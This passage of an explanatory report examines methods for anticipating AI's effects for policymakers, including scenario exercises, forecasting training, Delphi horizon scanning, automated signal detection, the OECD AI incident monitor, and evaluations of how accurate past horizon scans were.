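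After studying a single scenario, port experts changed their judgements in ways that depended on which scenario it was. When they revised their view of an investment that was useful in their scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all revised judgements. When they revised their view of one that was wasteful in their scenario, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% overall. The comparison is a little circular, because the same experts' votes decided which investments counted as useful or wasteful. But if the effect is real, a ministry that reads only one scenario, such as *AI 2027*, will tend to favour policies that suit that scenario.

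In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The options ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later.

| Option | Share of choices before | Share after all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible: specific projects) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
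| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible: money set aside) | 7% | 11% |

The two most flexible options rose from 20% of choices to 34%. This is the best evidence that scenarios lead people to keep their options open, but it has several weaknesses. The agencies wanted advice from everyone present, so there was no control group that spent the day discussing investments without scenarios. The questionnaire identified the more flexible options, and this may have hinted at the desired answer. The experts were also not accountable for their recommendations, and nobody yet knows whether the flexible options were better.

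### Scenario training and probability training

A forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies had a stronger design, with random assignment and known outcomes. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) assigned 1,593 volunteers to one of three training conditions (none, scenario or probability) and one of three ways of working (alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in a team). Scenario and probability training each took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then forecast political events over eight months, and 85 questions closed in time for scoring.

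Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and map them as branching trees. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The scores below are Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. They run from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

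| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | Team, first week | Team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. The gap between the two was modest (p = 0.026, so chance alone would produce one at least this large about 3% of the time). By the last week of a question, working in a team made more difference than either kind of training.

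Even the modest gap may not be reliable. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed the same year but included only the 384 forecasters who had answered more than 30 questions. Probability training improved their scores by 10% and scenario training by 11%, with no significant difference between the two. The smaller sample made any real difference harder to detect. Trained forecasters also tended to answer fewer questions, so the 30-question cutoff may have distorted the comparison by removing different kinds of people from each group.

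These results seem to conflict with Tetlock's finding that scenarios made experts less accurate, but the tournament combined imagining futures with warnings about the errors he had found. Tetlock was on the tournament team, and its scenario training told people not to predict too much change or give probabilities that added up to more than 100%. No group received the warnings alone, so we can't tell whether imagining futures helped or only the warnings did. The volunteers also didn't read polished narratives by other people, which is how most officials encounter AI scenarios.

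### Is accuracy the wrong test?

Scenario planners have a good reply to much of this. According to Tetlock and Scoblic's *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), planners think there are so many possible futures that people can judge only whether each is plausible, not how probable it is. They use scenarios to make people consider events they would otherwise ignore and choose adaptable plans. Herman Kahn called this benefit "ersatz experience" (quoted in Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020), and it matters most when there is no past case to learn from. On this view, scenarios should be judged by how well they prepare people, not by whether readers give accurate probabilities.

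The shift toward flexible investments supports this reply, as does the number of experts who changed their advice without becoming more or less confident overall. Tversky and Kahneman also accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

But probability still matters when flexibility costs money. Suppose a retraining centre for one occupation costs £20 million, and a centre that can switch between occupations costs £23 million. If demand shifts, converting the cheaper centre will cost another £20 million. The flexible centre is worth the extra £3 million only if the chance of a shift is above 3/20, or 15%. An official who thinks the chance is 10% should choose the cheaper one. If vivid scenarios raised that estimate by the same proportion as the experts' total for Canada,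 it would become 16%, and the official would choose the flexible centre. So a preference for flexibility could result from unpacking, and none of these experiments can rule that out.

Whether this does harm depends on people's initial estimates. If officials have barely considered an event and give it a 2% chance when the true chance is 10%, a scenario that makes it seem more likely will improve their judgement. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's experts generally erred in the other direction, giving too much probability to change before any exercise. AI may be different, since forecasters in the 2025 survey underestimated AI companies' revenue and AI's skill at security tasks. Scenarios of rapid change could therefore have corrected some forecasts about AI, even if the same method misled experts about Canada.

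None of these experiments used scenarios about AI, so how far their results apply to AI is partly a guess. In the first two freight workshops, after studying one scenario, experts changed only about 36% of the judgements they had been most certain of. At the state transport department, they changed about 70% of the judgements they had been less certain of. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because someone who is already certain can't become more certain. But most officials are probably less certain about AI than freight planners are about ports, so a persuasive story may change their judgements more.

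RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have applied *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method that combines scenarios with forecasts, to a question about AI agents. That was a demonstration, not a test of people's judgement. A government could run such a test cheaply when it next publishes a set of scenarios. It could randomly assign half of a group of officials to read the full narratives and the other half to read a plain list of the same facts and possible outcomes. Both groups would then estimate the chances of specific events and choose between a fixed plan and a flexible one. Any difference between the groups would come from the storytelling, and within a year or two the government could check which group's estimates were more accurate.

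## How does horizon scanning for AI work?

Scenario writers get much of their material from horizon scanning. Conservation scientists have developed the method in unusual detail. They began annual scans in 2009 to catch new threats to wildlife, and researchers in other fields have since adopted their approach.

### New issues and known ones

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory scanning from issue-centred scanning. Exploratory scanners search widely for issues that nobody has listed yet, while issue-centred scanners track a known issue for further signs that it is growing or fading. For example, an official doing exploratory scanning might find a first report of job applicants using AI agents to bargain over pay. Checking every quarter how many applicants do this would then be issue-centred scanning.

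Exploratory scanners benefit from unusual sources, such as social media posts and trade newsletters, and have to put up with many false alarms. Issue-centred scanners need to measure the same thing in the same way each time, or they can't tell whether anything has changed.

Scanners have to decide what to leave out. The US Forest Service tried a pilot scan of "natural resources and the environment", found the topic too broad and narrowed it to forests. "AI" is probably too broad for the same reason. "AI agents in office work over the next five years" is specific enough to search for, but a narrower topic also makes it more likely that the important development lies outside it.

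### The Delphi-style procedure

The conservation scientists' version of a Delphi study works like this:

1. About 25 experts spend several months looking for issues in papers, reports, websites and conferences.
2. Each expert anonymously submits short summaries of two to five issues, and a facilitator sends the full list to everyone.
3. The experts score each issue anonymously for its combination of novelty, plausibility and potential impact.
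4. The facilitator keeps the highest-scoring issues, about twice as many as the final list will hold.
5. Each expert investigates about five of these, never their own and usually outside their own field, and collects evidence for and against them.
6. The group meets to discuss each issue without knowing who proposed it. They ask, among other things, whether it is really new or an old issue under a new name.
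7. Everyone scores the issues again in private, and the group publishes the top 15.

Twenty-five experts would submit 50 to 125 issues, and 12% to 30% of those issues would reach the final list. If the shortlist has 30 issues and each expert investigates five, about four people would examine each one.

Wintle and colleagues explain that people from other fields have fewer preconceptions about an issue, and the specialists will contribute their knowledge in the discussion anyway. They have also found that participants drift towards issues that are important but already well known. To counter this, organisers can ask everyone whether they had heard of each issue before, and drop the familiar ones. A group of 25 experts who attend the same conferences may also all miss the same things, so an open call for suggestions helps by bringing in people from outside those circles.

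### A small example

In an invented example, a labour ministry wants to find two new AI issues and asks four people to score five candidates from 1 to 10. Fake videos in election campaigns score highest, but the facilitator removes that issue because all four people had already heard of it, which leaves four candidates.

| Candidate issue | First scores | Mean | Second scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
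| Insurers stop covering mistakes by AI agents | 8, 3, 7, 4 | 5.5 | 9, 7, 8, 8 | 8.0 |
| Applicants' AI agents bargain over pay with employers' agents | 6, 7, 6, 6 | 6.25 | 7, 8, 6, 7 | 7.0 |
| Employers keep an AI copy of a departing worker's know-how | 5, 8, 4, 7 | 6.0 | 4, 6, 4, 5 | 4.75 |
| AI tutors write school-leavers' references | 7, 5, 5, 5 | 5.5 | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.5 |

Between the two rounds, a labour economist who knows little about insurance finds that two insurers have already rewritten their policies. A teacher looks into the AI copies and decides they mostly raise an old question about who owns what employees learn at work. The insurance issue rises from joint last to first, and the AI copies drop off the list.

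The first averages were all close to 6, which hid a sharp disagreement. Wintle and colleagues suggest checking for this with a statistic such as Kendall's W, which is 0 if the scorers' rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here m is the number of scorers and n the number of issues. To find S, the facilitator adds up the ranks each issue received, then sums the squared differences between those totals and their average. In the first round the totals are 10, 9, 10 and 11, so S is 2 and W is 0.025. In the second round they are 5, 7, 14 and 14, so S is 66 and W is 0.825.

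The second figure shows that the panel now largely agrees, but all four members could still be wrong. Critics have said that the Delphi method confuses opinion with systematic prediction. There is evidence that it produces better group judgements than ordinary meetings, but researchers have rarely checked how many of the issues chosen in horizon scans later mattered.

### From keywords to patents

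A panel can read only a small part of what people publish, so many organisations use software to collect material. The simplest kind searches for keywords. The Australian government has used one such system since 2006 to watch for animal and plant diseases. It searches news, research and social media for words such as "outbreak" or "dead", and registered users promote the items they consider important. The system once found a report of a virus at a British oyster farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Failed farms were selling their equipment abroad, so Australia began to decontaminate all such equipment on arrival.

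Keyword searches work only if someone knows which words to look for. Before 2022, nobody could have searched for "prompt injection", a way of hijacking a chatbot with hidden instructions, because the term did not exist.

In 2010 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, invited proposals for FUSE, a programme to find new terms automatically. The programme's hypothesis was that an emerging technology leaves traces in scientific papers and patents. The software would scan both in English and Chinese, pick out terms that seemed to be emerging, and give analysts the evidence for each.

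In *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues describe a system of this kind from the defence company BAE Systems. Innovation analysts traditionally count citations, but Chinese patents lack references to earlier patents, so this system also analyses the text. It extracts technical terms and calculates more than 200 indicators. These include how many inventors use a term, whether it appears in a patent's legal claims, and whether authors have begun to abbreviate it. A statistical model then combines some of the indicators to estimate whether use of the term will rise significantly within three years.

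On Chinese patents, the system flagged 47% of the terms that later rose, and 61% of the terms it flagged did rise. If 100 terms were about to rise, it would flag 47 of them and miss the other 53, and it would also raise about 30 false alarms.

The best indicators measured a term's past growth. The system is therefore probably better at spotting technologies that are already spreading than the ones scanners most want to find, which have barely appeared. The growing use of a term is also little guide to a technology's social effects. A ministry could not work out what will happen to junior office workers from a surge in patents that mention AI agents. People still have to make that connection, and in GO-Science's *Automating Horizon Scanning using Artificial intelligence (AI)* the British team describes using software only to flag phrases for its human scanners to investigate.

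### Language models as scanners

Language models reduce the need to guess the right search terms. A scanner can ask a model whether each of 10,000 articles describes a new way AI is changing hiring, whatever terms the articles use. The model can also group similar articles, summarise them and propose signals of its own.

*AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum and OECD, 2025) reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight practitioners from 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work. Of those, 69% used it for analysing trends, 63% for developing scenarios and 60% (about 67 people) for horizon scanning.

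Most of them used AI for simple tasks such as gathering and summarising documents, which made their work about 10–15% faster. Some used it to challenge their own ideas. Very few had built it into the whole process, with their own tools for collecting documents and detecting signals. In the private sector, 93% thought they had the skills to use AI for foresight, compared with 53% in the public sector. Confidentiality rules also keep public-sector staff from giving internal documents to AI systems.

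Respondents most often complained that AI's output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. They also thought that AI struggles to identify unlikely developments because it learns from existing knowledge. A model that proposes signals may therefore share a human panel's tendency to favour what everyone is already discussing. The survey recorded only people's impressions and did not compare scans made with and without AI, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

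Comparing a model fairly with a human panel is difficult. Researchers could give a model documents from 2019 and ask which developments would matter, but a model trained on later text has the rise of chatbots in 2022 in its training data. A good score might only reflect that data. To avoid this, researchers would have to record the choices of a model and a human panel today, then wait several years to see which developments mattered.

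### How governments organise scanning

The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) studies 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025. It describes widely varying practices, from government units to international initiatives, and growing use of AI to analyse the material. The technologies it highlights include advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering. Organisers find early signals hard to interpret, and the OECD sees a need for robust standards and more international collaboration. Fraunhofer ISI, the German research institute that produced *Scan of scans*, contributed to the study and gathered 64 openly available scans.

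One reason to want standards is that scanners read each other's work. The Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking*, written for British officials, lists other organisations' scans among the normal sources. If five teams report the same AI issue, they may have discovered it independently or all read the same article. Readers can tell which happened only if each team records where its signals came from.

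Singapore has one of the longest-running government horizon-scanning programmes, the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, which began in 2004 after a review of national security. The deputy prime minister said its aim was "to help us anticipate and deal with shocks to our system" (quoted in RSIS, 2020). The programme covers many subjects besides technology, including housing and education.

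When Brockmann (2013) interviewed the programme's director, Lock Pin Chew, for *Integrating Foresight into Policy*, the programme had one centre that published on emerging risks, another that trained officials and ran workshops, and a third that tested methods and software. The software helps analysts search large amounts of text, map how issues are connected and store their discussions. Wintle and colleagues add that the programme uses sentiment analysis, which sorts text by whether it expresses positive, negative or neutral opinions.

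Chew said one of his biggest difficulties was persuading busy officials to take part. Projects got resources when managers thought them relevant, but he saw a danger in relying on their judgement. Foresight often produces counter-intuitive ideas that mainstream policymakers are unlikely to support, so these ideas need backing from the very top. Identifying new security risks is still one of the tasks of the programme's parent body, the National Security Coordination Secretariat (NSCS).

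For *Foresight on AI* (2025), staff at Policy Horizons Canada, the country's foresight centre, reviewed research, consulted officials and AI experts, and wrote ten "insights". Each covers the present situation, possible futures and their implications. In the insight on trust, for example, they report that Canadians' trust in AI fell by 6% between 2018 and 2024, while the share of people using it rose from 25% to 30% in a year. This contrast makes it useful for officials to ask whether distrust will eventually slow adoption.

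A year later, Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) combined 20 insights into four scenarios. Earlier insights about smart environments and children's data reappear in "AI everywhere all at once", where parents receive data from school sensors on how much their son fidgets. In "Algorithms in the shadows", AI is everywhere but unreliable, and a park sign warns hikers not to rely on AI if they meet a bear. Such details make an abstract signal easier to grasp, but they can also make it seem more likely than it is.

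The Canadian project also shows how quickly a scan of AI can become outdated. The February 2025 report described GPT-4 Turbo as currently considered the most powerful general-purpose AI, but OpenAI had released that model in November 2023 and replaced it well before the report appeared. The insight about trust did not depend on having the latest model, but an assessment of what criminals could do with AI might.

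### How an item enters the OECD's incident monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor runs every day and relies on software. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which AI leads to actual harm, for example to people's health, rights or property. A hazard is an event in which AI could plausibly lead to such harm. Suppose an insurer's AI agent wrongly rejects hundreds of valid claims, and newspapers report it. The story would go through five steps:

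1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups the articles about the story into one event and tags it as AI-related.
2. A small language model filters out events that seem to involve no harm or risk from AI. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label decides. If two of three articles describe only a possible harm, the event becomes a hazard.
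4. Another model uses three articles from prominent outlets to write a summary and record details such as the country, severity and type of harm.
5. Software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

About 1,000 events go through this process each day. The OECD says in one place that about 10 a day enter the monitor and in another that 30 do, so 1% to 3% get through.

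The software adds new articles to an event for four days. The monitor will probably treat anything later as a separate event, so it could count the insurer's failure twice if a newspaper published an investigation a month afterwards. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it says reported incidents are likely only a subset of all incidents. It plans to add direct submissions and court rulings.

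The monitor is also badly suited to gradual change. If thousands of firms each hire one fewer junior worker, newspapers may have no event to report, even though the combined effect could be larger than that of any incident on the list.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A falling share does not mean that a problem is shrinking. If privacy reports rose from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, their share would drop from 10% to 5%.

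### Measuring what AI can do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models directly, so it can detect a dangerous ability before it causes an incident. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The tests covered areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and ranged from exam-style questions to attacks on simulated computer networks. The best models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. The institute also studies how people use AI, and found that over a third of UK citizens had used it for emotional support or social interaction. It warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

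One of the institute's measures is task length, as in the OECD's scenarios, but for hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that it was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 the institute had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year.

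Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends, and the test began to run out of difficult tasks. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that only six tasks in the test would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. The institute had limited how much text the models could process on each task, and without that limit their success rates were too high to calculate a task length. Officials following this measure could see that AI was improving quickly but not how capable it had become, and the institute began building harder tests.

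### What news, language and secrecy hide

A news-based monitor counts an incident only if it becomes known, is reported by a source the monitor follows, and is classified correctly. Suppose AI causes 200 incidents in a year. People outside the company learn of 40% of them, newspapers cover a quarter of those, the monitor's sources include 80% of that coverage, and its models classify 90% of it correctly. The monitor would then show about 14 incidents (200 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9). If journalists became more interested in AI and covered half of the known incidents, it would show about 29, even though no more harm had occurred. A government that used the raw count as a trigger for new rules could therefore be reacting to a change in news coverage.

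The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between countries, because a country with many technology reporters will seem to have more incidents than one with few. In the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025), foresight practitioners warn that reliance on English-language and Western sources can hide weak signals from elsewhere. When the OECD's software picks articles to summarise, it ranks outlets within their own country, which helps smaller countries' newspapers but can't recover an event that no outlet covered. Language models have made translation cheap, so finding and including local sources is probably the harder task now.

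Secrecy is harder to overcome. A company that finds a fault in its own AI system often has little reason to announce it. Governments sometimes keep quiet too, and Wintle and colleagues note that a country might delay reporting a suspected oyster virus to protect its trade. The AI Security Institute sees more than the public because developers give it access to some models before release. But according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It also withholds the details of its most dangerous tests, for good reason, so outsiders can't fully check them.

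The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. At that stage there may be no customers to complain and nothing for journalists to test.

Outsiders can track AI capabilities, with a delay, by testing open models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a scanner who can test only open models will underestimate the length of task the best released systems can complete by a factor of roughly two to three. The error will be larger for models that companies use internally before releasing them.

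## How often do horizon scans identify what later matters?

The few published checks of old horizon scans come mostly from conservation and medicine. *Monitoring Emerging Issues* (Hines, Baldwin and colleagues, 2021) gives one likely reason for the shortage. Futurists have advised clients for decades to keep tracking the issues on their lists, but clients rarely want to pay for it, and participants return to their regular jobs once a project ends.

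### The 2009 conservation scan

The annual conservation scans began because conservationists had missed an issue. In 2006 President George Bush announced a programme for biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) write in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, though they might have foreseen it if they had been looking.

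*Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the 15 topics from the first scan, conducted in 2009. Five had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to collect environmental data. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. The success rate is 33% if only widespread effects count, and 73% if moderate ones count too.

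To judge the topics, the team wrote a short review of each, counted its mentions in scientific papers and the news before and after 2009, and scored its change in importance. Counting mentions is less subjective, but a topic can attract many papers without affecting wildlife much. Sutherland, who helped run the original scan, later wrote a summary with Ockendon that is more favourable than the review. It says "almost all" the issues grew in importance, although four of the 15 had little or no effect.

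The scan raised issues that were new to many conservation organisations. Wintle and colleagues report that about three-quarters of those surveyed in 2010 had not heard of microplastics, and more than half had not heard of synthetic meat. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* estimates that the conservation scans identified both issues about six years before they caught the public's attention. Sutherland and colleagues found little relationship between participants' expertise and the topics chosen over ten years of scans, which suggests that experts did not simply promote their own subjects.

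A scan can also identify the right subject but miss the effect that mattered. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* looks back at a 2020 scan that had listed, before the Covid-19 pandemic, the risk of diseases passing from animals to people. The 2020 team had not considered how such a pandemic might affect conservation. Whether the entry counts as a success depends on how the grader reads it.

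### Four ways to measure accuracy

A success rate calculated only from the topics that scanners listed doesn't account for those they dismissed. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) therefore evaluated horizon scanning the way a medical test is evaluated. It compared predictions by the National Horizon Scanning Centre, which warned the UK health service about new treatments, with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later.

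Their published percentages fit the following counts, which are a reconstruction from those percentages.

| | Had a significant impact | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted an impact | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| Centre predicted none | 2 | 84 | 86 |
| Total | 7 | 115 | 122 |

Sensitivity is the share of important technologies that the centre flagged. Specificity is the share of unimportant ones that it dismissed. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged technologies that turned out to be important:

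$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{5}{5+2} = 71\%$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{84}{84+31} = 73\%$$

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{5}{5+31} = 14\%$$

Negative predictive value, the share of dismissed technologies that were unimportant, was 84/86, or 98%. The figure is high largely because 94% of all the technologies were unimportant. Dismissing every technology would have been right 94% of the time but would have missed all the important ones.

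The centre caught most of the important technologies but raised about six false alarms for each one. This may be a good trade-off if a false alarm takes a few days of an analyst's time and a miss leaves hospitals unprepared. But the sensitivity figure is very uncertain because it appears to be based on only seven important technologies. Simpson and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 92%.

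The 14% positive predictive value also depends on how rare important technologies are among the candidates. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 53% if 30% of the candidates mattered, and under 3% if only 1% did. An AI scan by equally skilled people could therefore produce a much better or worse list, depending on the share of candidates that mattered.

Like a published scenario, an early warning can change the outcome it predicts. Simpson and colleagues note that health services use warnings to control how new treatments spread, so a successful warning may look like a false alarm. If four of the 31 false alarms were in fact successful warnings, the corrected positive predictive value would be 9/36, or 25%.

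In a similar case from conservation, Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues (2014) report in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* that an earlier scan helped alert American food-safety regulators to the harm that sterile farming might do to wildlife. They consider preventing threats arguably the greatest value of scanning, but a prevented threat would not count as a success in a later check of which threats had materialised. They also think some unlikely issues belong on a list because their effects would be so large, so a scan in which every topic came true would probably have been too cautious.

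### What the ranking of invasive species added

In 2013 experts listed 92 non-native species that might arrive in Great Britain within ten years, establish themselves and harm wildlife. *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (Peyton, Rorke and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 of them (34%) had arrived by the end of 2022.

| Rank in 2013 | Species listed | Arrived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
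| 1–10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 31–92 | 62 | 15 | 24% |

Twelve of the 20 top-ranked species arrived (60%), compared with 19 of the other 72 (26%). An agency that could watch for only 20 species would have covered 12 of the arrivals by following the ranking and about seven by choosing at random. Nearly all of this advantage came from the top ten. Species ranked 11 to 20 arrived only slightly more often than those ranked below 30, so the experts could pick out the most obvious candidates but had trouble ordering the rest.

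Ranking species by whether they had been recorded in Great Britain before might have worked almost as well as the experts' ranking. In Peyton and colleagues' statistical model, a listed species had a 52% chance of arriving if it had been recorded there before and a 23% chance if it had not. That is close to the split between the experts' top 20 and the rest. This rule works only on a list that experts have already drawn up, and people may look harder for species they have seen before. Still, a scan that ranks its topics should outperform a simple rule like this before anyone credits the experts' judgement.

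A species can also arrive without becoming a problem. Only nine of the 31 species had formed lasting wild populations, and the check did not measure how much harm they did. Officials had removed a few others, including the yellow-legged hornet, which preys on bees, so the warning may be part of the reason more species had not become established.

*Trouble on the horizon* argues that a horizon scan should look for longer-term changes, such as new trade or technology, that will shape future invasions, and that listing particular species is not horizon scanning at all. Naming a species already common across the Channel is easier than identifying such changes. The British results are therefore better evidence about watch lists of known threats than about searches for new ones.

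### Why scanners rarely know what they missed

The invasive-species study is unusual because it also counted the arrivals that experts had not listed. Great Britain's database of non-native species recorded 112 of these over the same period, so the scan had listed 31 of 143 arrivals, or 22%.

That figure is too harsh, because the experts meant to list only harmful species. In a quick review, Peyton and colleagues judged that 24 of the 112 might be harmful and were unsure about another 22. Counting the 24 as misses gives a sensitivity of 31/55, or 56%. Adding the uncertain 22 lowers it to 31/77, or 40%. They warn that some of these species may have been impossible to identify as threats with the information available in 2013.

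Most scans have no such database to be checked against. A grader can look up each topic on a list of 15, but nobody keeps a register of everything that came to matter in conservation or in society. Someone has to compile one afterwards and decide how important a development must be to count and how narrowly to define it, since "social media" could be one missed issue or 20.

One solution is to compare a scan's choices with someone else's list. In *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012) compared the choices of England's health horizon-scanning centre with databases kept by users of its scans and by similar centres abroad. This can reveal drugs that one centre overlooked, but not those that every centre overlooked.

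*PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of the technologies a Spanish programme had identified through its main sources later received a full official assessment. This resembles a positive predictive value, but the scan exists partly to inform the choice of what to assess, so some technologies may have been assessed because they were on the list. Measuring sensitivity would require the share of all assessed technologies that the scan had already identified.

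Horizon scanners could learn more by keeping a record of the ideas they reject. The 2014 conservation scan started with 81 suggestions and published 15, so a later grader could also check the other 66. Suppose 20 of the 81 had become important ten years later, including eight of the published 15. The positive predictive value would be 8/15, or 53%, and the sensitivity 8/20, or 40%. This sensitivity would still be too high, because it leaves out important issues that nobody suggested.

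### When scanners grade themselves

Many of the people who check a scan helped to make it. Peyton and colleagues used the same group leaders in both exercises where they could, and they argue that this kept the judgements consistent. The overlap probably did little to distort the results, because whether a species has arrived is mostly a matter of record. A greater problem in their study is that officials and volunteers were looking out for species on the list, so some unlisted species may have arrived unnoticed. That would make the scan look more accurate than it was.

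Self-grading is a bigger problem when the outcome is "importance", because scanners, like scenario writers, can interpret their own vague wording generously. The ECRI Institute, an American health research organisation, judged 15 of 20 of its early predictions about four technologies accurate, but it compared them with its own updated forecasts. This check would have missed any mistake that the early and updated forecasts shared.

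Blind grading would make such checks fairer, because graders can't favour the published topics if they don't know which ones they are. The organisers could mix the published topics with the rejected ones, remove the labels and ask outsiders how important each had become.

### Getting the date right

Even a correct entry is of limited use if the development comes years earlier or later than expected. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compares predicted and actual dates for 123 drugs that the European regulator approved between 2009 and 2013. Drug companies had told the English health scanners when they expected to apply for approval and when they expected to get it. Doos and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it was within a month of the actual date.

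By that standard, 44% of the application dates and 24% of the approval dates were accurate. Companies partly control when they apply, which may explain the difference. Most approvals came later than predicted.

Predictions made closer to approval were only slightly more likely to be accurate. Of those made within two years of approval, 17 of 63 (27%) were accurate, compared with 9 of 45 (20%) of the earlier ones. The paper's abstract gives a figure of almost two-thirds for the later predictions, but the results section shows that this is the share of all accurate predictions that companies made within two years of approval.

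The study probably overstates how accurately the companies predicted dates, because it includes only drugs that won approval and leaves out predictions for drugs that then failed. Scanners who rely on AI companies for launch dates should expect similar problems, since these companies also know their products well and benefit from sounding confident.

### What carries over to AI?

None of these evaluations covered a scan of AI, so they don't show how well scanners working between 2015 and 2021 anticipated large language models, cheap synthetic media or AI companions. Even specialists in horizon scanning can underestimate a development in a neighbouring field. In a passage that seems to date from about 2019, Wintle and colleagues wrote that computers "may never outperform humans at natural language understanding", although this was a hedged comment about software for scanners, not an entry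 in a list of emerging issues. Sutherland and Ockendon also say they have struggled to find participants who understand the wide range of new technologies.

Grading the older AI scans would require a rule for what counts as a hit. Sutherland and Ockendon find that specific issues work better than vague ones, and the same standard could apply here, as these invented entries show.

| Development | Too vague to count | Specific enough to count |
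|---|---|---|
| Large language models | AI will change office work | One program will write, translate and answer questions well enough for everyday use |
| Cheap synthetic media | Misinformation will grow | Anyone will be able to fake a person's voice or face at almost no cost |
| AI companions | People will interact more with machines | Many people will confide in chatbots, and some will come to depend on them |

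The date of the entry also matters. AI-generated fake videos were in the news by 2018, and in 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs. A scanner who listed either in 2021 was describing a known issue.

Horizon scanning is probably harder for AI than for wildlife conservation because AI changes faster. Conservationists had about six years between listing microplastics and seeing them become a public concern. The AI Security Institute's measure of AI hacking ability was growing almost sixfold a year by early 2026. A panel that meets annually could reject an idea as implausible at one meeting and find it in use at the next. Companies also develop much of the technology in secret, so outsiders may see no early signs.

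AI's effects also depend on how people use it. A mussel that blocks water pipes in one country will probably block them in another, but a chatbot could help one lonely person practise conversation and lead another to withdraw from friends. People running a scan therefore have to anticipate how a product will be used as well as the product itself. The South African scan fell short in this way on pandemics.

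In other ways AI should be easier. Graders would not have to wait ten years, so scanners could learn from their mistakes while they still remembered their reasoning. Peyton and colleagues found that a species was more likely to reach Great Britain if it was already present in more countries nearby. Scanners can use test scores and prices, which are public for many AI systems, in a similar way. An ability that exists but is still too expensive for most users is a good candidate for a watch list.

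Prices can even suggest roughly when adoption will happen. Suppose an AI agent can already handle a complicated insurance claim for £90, and insurers would adopt it at £10. The price would reach £10 in two years if it fell threefold a year, in a little over three years if it fell twofold, and in about 15 months if it fell sixfold. A scanner could check the price every few months and revise the date, but would still have to ask insurers whether they planned to replace their junior staff or have them handle more claims.

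## What is a regulatory sandbox for AI, and how does it run?

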